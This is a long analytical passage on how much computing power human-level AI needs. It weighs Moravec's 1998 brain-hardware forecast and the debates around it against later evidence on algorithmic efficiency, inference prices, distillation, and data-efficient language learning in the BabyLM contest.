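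Recognising which memories a new experience resembles is another candidate, because it might involve all of a person's memories at once. A crude program could compare the new experience with every stored byte ten times a second, at one operation per byte. With Byrnes's estimate of 10 to 100 GB, that takes 10^11 to 10^12 operations a second. If the brain uses around 10^15 operations a second for this task, it is at least 1,000 times less efficient than the crude program. Christiano's claim could still hold for this task if people store far more than Byrnes thinks, or if each comparison takes hundreds of operations.

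Confirming the claim using Carlsmith's figure would require a proof that one human task needs at least 10^13 operations a second. The lower bound for reading a video feed is more than 100,000 times lower. Christiano may still be right about the full list, but a forecaster can't use his argument to dismiss estimates far below 10^15.

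## Moravec's forecast of brain-scale hardware by the 2020s

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030. Such forecasts usually estimate how much computation would be enough and when people could afford it, because nobody can prove the minimum needed to do a brain's work. Moravec expected the programs to follow the hardware quickly because he thought AI improved about as fast as its researchers' computers did. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned this expectation about programs, and other commentators questioned the 100 million MIPS estimate.

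### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small region of the image. Moravec counts these signals as detections of an edge or a movement, at ten a second for each region. He had spent years writing vision programs for robots, and in his experience one such detection takes about 100 instructions. The retina's work then comes to:

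10^6 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimates that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He multiplies his figure for the retina, 1,000 MIPS, by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS for the brain. He also allows one byte of memory for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 million megabytes. This works out to one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the same ratio as in computers of the time, and he takes the match as a sign that both figures are about right.

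Moravec estimates what nerve tissue accomplishes, not how many events happen inside it. Divided among 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS is only 1,000 instructions per second each, which he says is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He envisions efficient programs that each do the job of about 1,000 neurons. His figure is therefore much closer to quantity (c), the compute needed to run the brain's algorithms directly, than to quantity (b), the compute needed to simulate the brain's parts.

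Simulating nerve cells in full can take far more computation than Moravec's estimate allows, even for the retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a Physics Forums thread with the same title as Moravec's paper, quotes John Stevens's estimate, from a 1985 magazine article, that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to fully simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell's activity. If the simulation took three minutes on a Cray doing 10^8 operations a second, one cell would need nearly 2,000 times as much computation as Moravec allows for the whole retina.

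Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, doubted that the retina is a fair sample. It is flat, highly optimised and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He counted spikes between columns of cortical neurons instead and estimated 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting switching events was not very useful, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

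That reply does not help with the step from retina to brain, where the answer depends heavily on what one scales by:

| Scaled by | Brain divided by retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Volume | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The last row assumes that the retina has about a billion synapses, as implied by an estimate from Rahul Sarpeshkar that Carlsmith cites in his report for Coefficient Giving. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count and got 10^13 operations a second. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold.

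Moravec preferred to scale by volume rather than by neuron count because two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computation per unit of volume. But he conceded that the retina could do more computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, because vision matters so much and the tissue has to be thin, or less, because it also has to be transparent. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) calls scaling from the retina to the whole brain a "risky extrapolation" that must do until there is something better.

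The retina also does more than Moravec's estimate includes. According to Carlsmith, it anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjusts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Two neural networks from 2017 and 2019 that predict the retina's output spikes need 10^14 and 10^13 FLOP/s when scaled up to a million fibres, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

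These networks may overstate the compute required, because predicting every spike is harder than detecting edges and nobody designed the networks to minimize compute. Compute also need not grow in proportion to the number of cells. The 2019 network uses about 20 billion FLOP for each second of one cell's output, but Carlsmith reports that it could cover 2,500 cells for only 22.4 billion, because the cells can share most of the computation. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS is a reasonable estimate for the functions he names, but probably too low for everything the retina does.

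### Why programs should follow hardware

Moravec's evidence that hardware limits AI comes largely from machine vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. With 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of grey, as a smart bomb does, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text improved similarly. At around 10 MIPS they used detectors for the parts of letters that programmers had designed by hand, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

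Computers had become enormously faster since 1960, but AI had been disappointing. Moravec argues that this was because AI researchers did not get the faster machines. As funding shrank and research groups multiplied, they moved from computers costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000, and the power available to one program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. That power doubled every year from 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, had needed five hours to cross 30 metres. By the mid-1990s, robot vehicles were driving across the United States with little human help. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent its programmers their biggest machines, and chess programs improved steadily up to Deep Blue.

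Faster machines still need programs, and Moravec expected them to come from trial and error. He estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 "survival experiments", through small steps that were each useful. He thought engineers could follow the same path much faster. According to him, the memory of large computers grew about as much in a decade as the largest nervous systems had grown in a hundred million years. But this compares memory size with neuron count, so it doesn't show that programs' abilities were growing at the same rate.

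### Whose computer sets the pace?

Hanson asked whose computer speed AI progress was supposed to depend on. If it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the speed of the fastest computer available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had used a fast computer before 1990.

Moravec replied to Hanson that hardly anybody had used a supercomputer for AI, and that even the millions spent on the field over decades would not have bought a serious one. A few laboratories received a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but these communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, which two ordinary workstations could have matched. He accepted that taking computers from 99% of the laboratories and giving them to the other 1% would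 give those few a hundredfold increase in computing power, worth about seven years of hardware progress, but he expected the political reaction to cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, the plan would be worthwhile even with that loss.

Moravec then built a small model. He assumed a thousand researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and each using a computer that costs the same amount per year. He also assumed that a computer at that price provides 100 MIPS in the first year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that AI needs 10^8 MIPS.

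| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which each has 10^8 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

In the table, fewer people share the same computer budget. Spending the saved salaries on computers too would bring the dates forward by up to another year. Firing 99% of the researchers would therefore bring the dates forward by six or seven years at most, and the remaining ten people would have to make all the discoveries that a thousand would have made in twenty years. Moravec did not believe they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

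With this, Moravec gave up the simple claim that computing power alone sets the pace. Hanson said the model needed a production function, an equation giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing power and researchers. He added that if a large workforce were as productive per person as a small one, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait until hardware was cheap, and then hire millions of researchers.

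Economists have since tried to estimate such a function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far the companies replaced researchers with computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above one, more of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is zero, a company needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computers.

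Whitfill and Wu get 2.58 when they count research compute in FLOP, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they count it in experiments close to the size of the largest models. The answers differ because a FLOP became much cheaper over the decade, while the largest models grew so fast that one experiment at their scale became more expensive. The data aren't enough to determine which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

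An elasticity of substitution between labour and compute that is between zero and one would also limit how much researchers can do without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots an example with an elasticity of about 0.8, in which unlimited labour with a fixed amount of compute raises output at most 32-fold.

### The case for missing algorithms

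Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Many AI researchers avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. They blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge people had to write down, and a faster computer would not do that work for them.

The most prominent holder of this view was John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's doctoral adviser. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had argued that computers were a million times too slow. He used the example of early aeroplanes to argue that "with enough power anything will fly" and that engineers could refine the design once they had something in the air. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and that only the computing power to run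 them was missing.

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, called that claim "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough. According to Moravec, McCarthy used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

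McCarthy's best argument was that researchers could test a program without fast hardware, because a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one if it has enough memory and time. By Moravec's figures, processing one picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points as thoroughly as a person does would take about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. A newer machine would take nine hours. If researchers had the right program and lacked only speed, they could have shown that it worked by running it overnight, but nobody did so.

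Chess later provided similar evidence. Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, so by then only the program was missing. Another commentator in 1998, Włodzisław Duch, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would make huge numbers of logical inferences per second, but had achieved little. He thought speed was necessary but that the program's structure mattered too.

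Moravec replied to Duch that scale still mattered more than most of the field believed. A human brain is about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. Yet AI researchers were working with machines that he thought were a hundred million times too weak. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he grants that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second.

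His 1976 essay contains a better answer to McCarthy's test, which is that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. At 44 hours a picture, a laboratory could process fewer than 200 a year. Researchers can demonstrate a finished program in a single overnight run, but they may need millions of runs to find that program.

The image classifier ResNet-152 uses 10^10 FLOP per picture. A 1 MIPS computer that managed one FLOP per instruction could classify a picture in under three hours, plus the time to read the network from disk, since it would not have fitted in memory. McCarthy was therefore right that a machine of his day could have run a program far better at recognising objects than anything then available. But training ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP, which that machine would have needed more than 300,000 years to perform. A computer running at 10^14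 FLOP/s can do it in a little over a day.

McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power, even if the finished program did not need it.

### The forecast against events

Moravec's date depended on how quickly computing became cheaper. Getting from 100 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes 20 doublings. Starting in 1998, one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, would reach that level in 2018. One doubling every 18 months would reach it in 2028, and one every two years in 2038.

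NVIDIA's V100 reached about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2017, but it was a data-centre chip that cost thousands of dollars. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 for about $1,600, and its 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s is close to Moravec's target, given how rough his estimate was. Adjusted for inflation, its price was a little under Moravec's $1,000, though a complete PC cost more. His forecast of hardware speed was therefore good, and even slightly cautious.

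The forecast holds for graphics cards, but they reach their full speed only on dense tables of numbers, and Moravec was thinking of general-purpose computers. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 GHz, manages 320,000 MIPS, about 300 times less than he forecast. Dan Clemmensen suggested in 1998 that cheap specialised chips might get there sooner. Moravec replied that such advantages tend to be fleeting, but for AI this one has lasted. The forecast was also wrong about memory. Moravec expected megabytes to keep pace with MIPS, but the graphics card has 24,000 megabytes, about 4,000 times less than the 100 million he wanted.

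The programs Moravec expected did not arrive on schedule. He predicted that by 2010 robots with 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard would do almost any simple chore. Ordinary PCs were well past that speed by 2010, but no such robot existed. Supercomputers had passed his earlier figure of 10^13 operations a second by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Moravec noted that these machines were not available for robotics, so we don't know what roboticists would have done with them.

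When the V100 appeared in 2017, programs could label photographs, transcribe speech and beat the best human Go players. None could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject or write software from a description. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few weeks after the RTX 4090 went on sale, could do both to some extent, though it often made up facts and lost track of long tasks. It ran in data centres, not on a gaming card. No language model finished the children's games *Pokémon Red* or *Pokémon Blue* until 2025.

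The frontier models of 2026 run at about the speed Moravec estimated for the brain, but on very different machines. At Ajeya Cotra's figure of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a model writing 100 tokens a second uses 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little under half his estimate. If each parameter takes two FLOP per token, the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. At one byte each, these parameters need more memory than eight RTX 4090s have, so companies run such models on groups of data-centre chips that serve many users at once.

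Training takes far more compute. Moravec predicted that factories would train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot. For a human-level robot, the training computer would perform 10^17 operations a second. It would need over six years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. Finishing in 100 days would require about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 23,000 times Moravec's figure for a brain.

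### Enough, necessary, or needed for the search

The claim that hardware was the bottleneck can mean that 10^14 operations a second is enough, and that human-level programs should appear soon after machines that fast become cheap. The predicted timing has been wrong so far. Four years after the RTX 4090 went on sale, no program that fits on one card can do everything a person can. Such a program may still be possible. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that the same card is enough, and the lack of such a program is only weak evidence against him, because nobody knows how to write one.

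It can also mean that AI could not have matched people with less hardware. Moravec's method can't show this, because a total counted from programs he knew shows only how much computing would be enough. Chess is a clear counterexample, though only for one task. His point about sensing is stronger, because a machine that cannot read its input in time cannot respond to it. But reading a video feed takes tens of millions of operations a second, far fewer than 10^14.

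The best-supported reading is that faster hardware let people find the programs. The vision and text-reading programs of the 1990s fit this reading, and so does ResNet-152. If it is right, the compute researchers have for experiments and training matters, which belongs to quantity (f), the cost of creating a system, and the date when one brain's worth of computing costs $1,000 has no special importance.

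Moravec considered the price of hardware important because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person. When David Villa asked in 1998 why governments or companies should not simply pay, Moravec answered that the project would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed in it. Yet his own description of robot training gives a reason to pay, since an expensive computer can train a program once and millions of cheaper machines can then run copies. AI companies now work this way. They have concentrated computing power in a few laboratories, as in Hanson's thought experiment, but have hired more researchers instead of firing them.

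Even on this reading, the delay between hardware and programs can vary. Hanson (2013), in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, distinguishes two ways faster computers could lead to better algorithms. Researchers may already know a method that works only on large machines, which becomes useful once those machines are affordable. Or they may have to try many new ideas, and then the delay depends on how many people are looking and how lucky they are. ResNet-152 involved both. Its basic training method was well known by the late 1980s but needed faster computers. The shortcut connections that made it possible to train 152 layers date from 2015, after graphics processors had let researchers experiment with deep networks for several years.

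## Image and language models: the same result for less compute

The first program to do a task usually uses far more compute than the task needs, because its makers only had to get it to work. Researchers can later put a lower bound on this excess. They choose one result, find the least compute that reaches it with each year's methods, and measure how far that amount falls.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Given a photograph, AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks on the same 1.28 million photographs and noted when each one matched that score. The compute is the number of passes through the photographs, times the number of photographs, times the FLOP for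 each:

- AlexNet (2012): 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion = 8.9 × 10^16 FLOP
- EfficientNet-b0 (2019): 4 × 1.28 million × 0.39 billion = 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP

Adding the operations that calculate how to adjust the network after each photograph roughly triples both totals, so their ratio is still 44. The compute needed to train a network to match AlexNet's result therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the trend in chips, would have given an improvement by a factor of 11 over the same years.

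Nearly all of this saving came from learning in fewer passes. The compute per photograph, which is also the inference compute, only halved. Another network, ShuffleNet, matched AlexNet in 2017 with one-eighteenth of the inference compute, a halving every 15 months. Training and inference compute fell at similar rates, but different networks did best on each.

The figure of 44 depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 passes over the training data, and counting only the compute up to that point lowers the figure to 30. Some later networks needed more compute than AlexNet to match its score, because researchers were competing for higher scores rather than trying to reach old ones with less compute. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to match it.

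Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 44 probably understates the total progress in this period, because it starts from AlexNet. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet's score, but AlexNet might have reduced it by a factor of a hundred or more.

### From images to text

Retraining a decade of language models would be very expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the trend statistically from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls as a model gets more parameters, N, and more training tokens, D:

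loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then treated each year's improvement in methods as if it increased N and D by fixed percentages. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two percentages determine how much the compute needed falls each year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

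Forecasters use such rates to calculate effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain from better methods, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. An error in the yearly rate compounds, as it did in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast.

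### The price of an answer

AI companies publish what they charge to run their models but rarely how many operations the models use, so most studies of inference track prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, finds that the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

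Prices can fall without any reduction in operations if chips get cheaper, software keeps them busier, or sellers accept thinner margins or losses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the savings from keeping chips busier always have a limit, presumably because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged in 2026 and attributes this to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips also reports that GPU rental prices rose that year, so cheaper hardware can't explain the fall in token prices.

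Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a test, so that a model with cheap tokens but very long answers did not look cheap. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep those prices close to cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices as well left about threefold a year for better algorithms. Hardware and margins account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3 a year. If algorithms also contributed threefold to Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, the other causes would account for a factor of about four, but the two studies cover different periods and tests.

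The rate also varies widely by task. Roodman and Bye find a 7- to 10-fold annual fall for games and a 16- to 19-fold annual fall for mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of reaching a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Costs on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast...* (2026).

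Prices may be falling faster for high scores because those scores are new, not because they are hard to reach. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. If so, part of the early fall in price does not come from using fewer operations.

Byrnes claims that engineers could bring the compute needed to run a brain-like system close to (c), the amount the brain's algorithms require, within three years. In that time, inference compute would fall 27-fold at the threefold annual rate and about fivefold at the rate for image classifiers. If the first system needed a thousand times as much compute as (c), neither rate would be enough, so Byrnes's claim would require either a first system that needs less compute or much faster progress than these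 averages.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running the best available model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because new models are bigger and reason for longer. Quantity (e), the inference compute of programs people can find, falls for each old task while companies spend more and more on new tasks.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation is one way to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Engineers first train a large model, called the teacher. They run it on many texts and record the probability it gives to each possible next token. Then they train a smaller model, the student, to produce the same probabilities. These give the student information that the texts alone don't, because they show which tokens other than the actual next one would have fitted and how well. The student usually performs better than a model of the same size trained only on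 the texts.

Suppose the teacher has 100 billion parameters and the student 10 billion. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two.

| Step | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Run the teacher to make examples | 200 billion | 4 × 10^22 |
| Train the student | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The student takes a tenth of the teacher's compute to run, but creating it took 4% more compute in total than creating the teacher. The student's own training accounts for 1% of that total.

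Pruning also starts from a large trained network. Engineers delete the connections that matter least, such as those with the smallest weights, then train the rest a little longer to recover lost accuracy. They may repeat this several times. Deleting scattered connections leaves zeros in the weight tables, but a GPU normally multiplies by those zeros anyway, so engineers who want faster answers often remove whole rows or layers.

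In both cases a small program can do the job, but engineers found it by first training a large one. Byrnes's idea that learning takes spare capacity would explain this, though the large model may not have been necessary. Somebody may find a way to train the small one directly, just as EfficientNet-b0 learned in four passes what AlexNet had learned in 90.

Distillation also complicates the measurement of progress. Counting only the student's training compute gives a hundredfold saving that depends on the teacher. Such savings are possible only at levels of performance that some model has already reached. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that algorithmic progress may be faster for existing capabilities than for new ones, and that effective compute does not distinguish the two. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*,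 argues that the compute needed to reach an existing level falls 60-fold each year, though a commenter gives several reasons why this may be an overestimate. *The Price of Progress* gives distillation as one possible reason why high scores became cheaper so quickly.

### Gains that grow with the computer

A single yearly rate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, the tested changes gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains from each change alone would have given 21.7-fold, so the changes partly duplicated each other.

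Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time. To reach a modest loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer, and for a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

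- replacing LSTMs with transformers: 352-fold
- dividing compute better between model size and training data: 3.7-fold
- everything else they included: 2.6-fold

The product is about 3,400, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the period might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

The extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude, and the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of the curve becomes a large one. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results at scale. The two measured points, 7.9 and 29, are firmer evidence that the advantage grows.

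If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A company might train the same kind of transformer every year, each time with about four times as much compute. Its method would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with the previous year's transformer. Researchers can easily confuse the effect of a larger budget with that of a better method in a statistical study, because budgets grew over time. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the effect of scale changes, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

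This counts against the claim that algorithms alone are the bottleneck, which John McCarthy defended against Moravec. Someone with a small computer and all the methods of 2023 would have received only a little of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI systems do AI research, even a large improvement in algorithms may not help until there is enough training compute to use them. But it also offers another explanation. Researchers had ever larger computers, so they may have looked for methods that suit large computers, and with a fixed amount of compute they might have found different ones. The historical record can't rule this out, and it provides no evidence about a method as unlike the transformer as the one Byrnes expects.

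Comparing old and new methods at several very different amounts of compute would give direct evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from models' test scores, describes this comparison but leaves it to future work.

### The compute used to find better methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. The transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs and a combined speed of 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One RTX 4090 is about as fast and, at full speed, could repeat the experiments in less than six days.

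About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with no more than eight H100s, the standard data-centre GPU of 2023. A quarter needed almost no training runs because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some of these needed many GPUs for a short test. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

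On this evidence, ideas were often scarcer than hardware. But Barnett counts only experiments reported in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work that checked whether an idea still helped in large models. That checking matters if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because a method that helps large models may look unimpressive in a small test. They consider it possible that some methods make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory without a large computer would reject those methods.

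Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes and tests new methods. A complete search for better ways to pre-train a language model took thousands of GPU-hours, even though the system tried most candidates on small amounts of data and gave full training runs only to those that passed. If its GPUs were as fast as H100s, which perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, every thousand hours allowed up to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, 90 times what the transformer took.

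A researcher could therefore have discovered the transformer on a machine as fast as a single modern gaming card, which fits McCarthy's side of the argument better than Moravec's. But getting most of the benefit from it took hundreds of times as much compute, which fits Moravec's side better.

### How much further the numbers can fall

Each result in these studies is the amount of compute that one known method needs, which is enough for the task but may be more than the minimum. A new record proves that the old amount was above the minimum, but doesn't show how far above it the new one is. The rate at which the amounts fall doesn't show this either. The operation count for the Fourier transform stayed at n log n for decades, which looked like a minimum until October 2026, and chess programs kept needing less compute long after they had beaten every human.

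By a rough estimate, AlexNet used at least 18 times as much inference compute as its task needs and, if a program has to process every number in the picture, at most about 5,000 times as much. The lower limit comes from ShuffleNet, which matched AlexNet with 4.3 × 10^7 FLOP per picture. The upper limit assumes at least one operation for each number. A picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers, so ShuffleNet used about 284 operations per number. If that kept halving every 15 months, it would reach one operation per number around 2027. The trend would then have to stop, unless a program could recognise the object without processing the whole picture.

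## Learning language from as many words as a child hears

Later image classifiers matched AlexNet with less compute mainly because they needed fewer passes over the same photographs. Language models may have room for a much larger reduction in compute, because people learn language from far fewer words than the models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about as many. At 1.3 tokens per word, each model's training text contained more than 100,000 times as many words as the child hears.

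Older estimates of the gap are smaller. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts it at three or four orders of magnitude, which is about right for GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens.

Language models use some of their extra text to learn things no child knows, such as tax law, several programming languages and the plots of thousands of novels. The gap in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of data, is therefore smaller than the gap in data. To measure the efficiency gap, researchers have to train models on as many words as a child hears and then give them tests that people can also take.

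### The effect on training compute

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, so compute grows with the amount of data. The six comes from three steps, each taking about two operations per parameter for each token. The first step predicts a token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total. The second passes the prediction error back through the model's layers, and the third calculates how much to adjust each parameter. LoRA, a way to adapt a trained model with less compute, leaves the original parameters fixed and skips most of the third step, so *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the compute ratio between full training and LoRA as six to four.

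A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

If a better method reached the same result with a model of the same size and a thousandth of the text, the total would fall to 6 × 10^21 operations. A thousand H100 graphics processors at full speed would finish training in 100 minutes instead of 70 days.

The full reduction in training compute requires that the model stay the same size and not process the text many times. In the formula, a token counts each time the model processes it, so training on the same 10 billion tokens a thousand times would reduce the text needed but not the compute. If the model had to be ten times larger, training compute would fall only a hundredfold, and running the model would take ten times as much compute.

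AI companies also train models on more text than they have to, in order to reduce inference compute. The usual advice for getting the best model out of a fixed training budget is 20 tokens per parameter, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want cheap inference use as many as 2,000. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that developers have reason to train a smaller model on more tokens because it costs less to run.

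### A contest with a child's allowance of words

In BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. They can choose their own text or take the official collection, which includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and an encyclopedia in simple English. Since 2025, models on the leaderboard may train on at most ten times their word allowance, counting repeats.

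The best-known test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%. Other tests measure whether a model can follow objects as they move between boxes, apply everyday knowledge, and learn a new language task after some extra training. Two more compare the model with people. One checks whether the words it gives low probability are the ones people find surprising, and the other checks whether it learns words in the same order as children.

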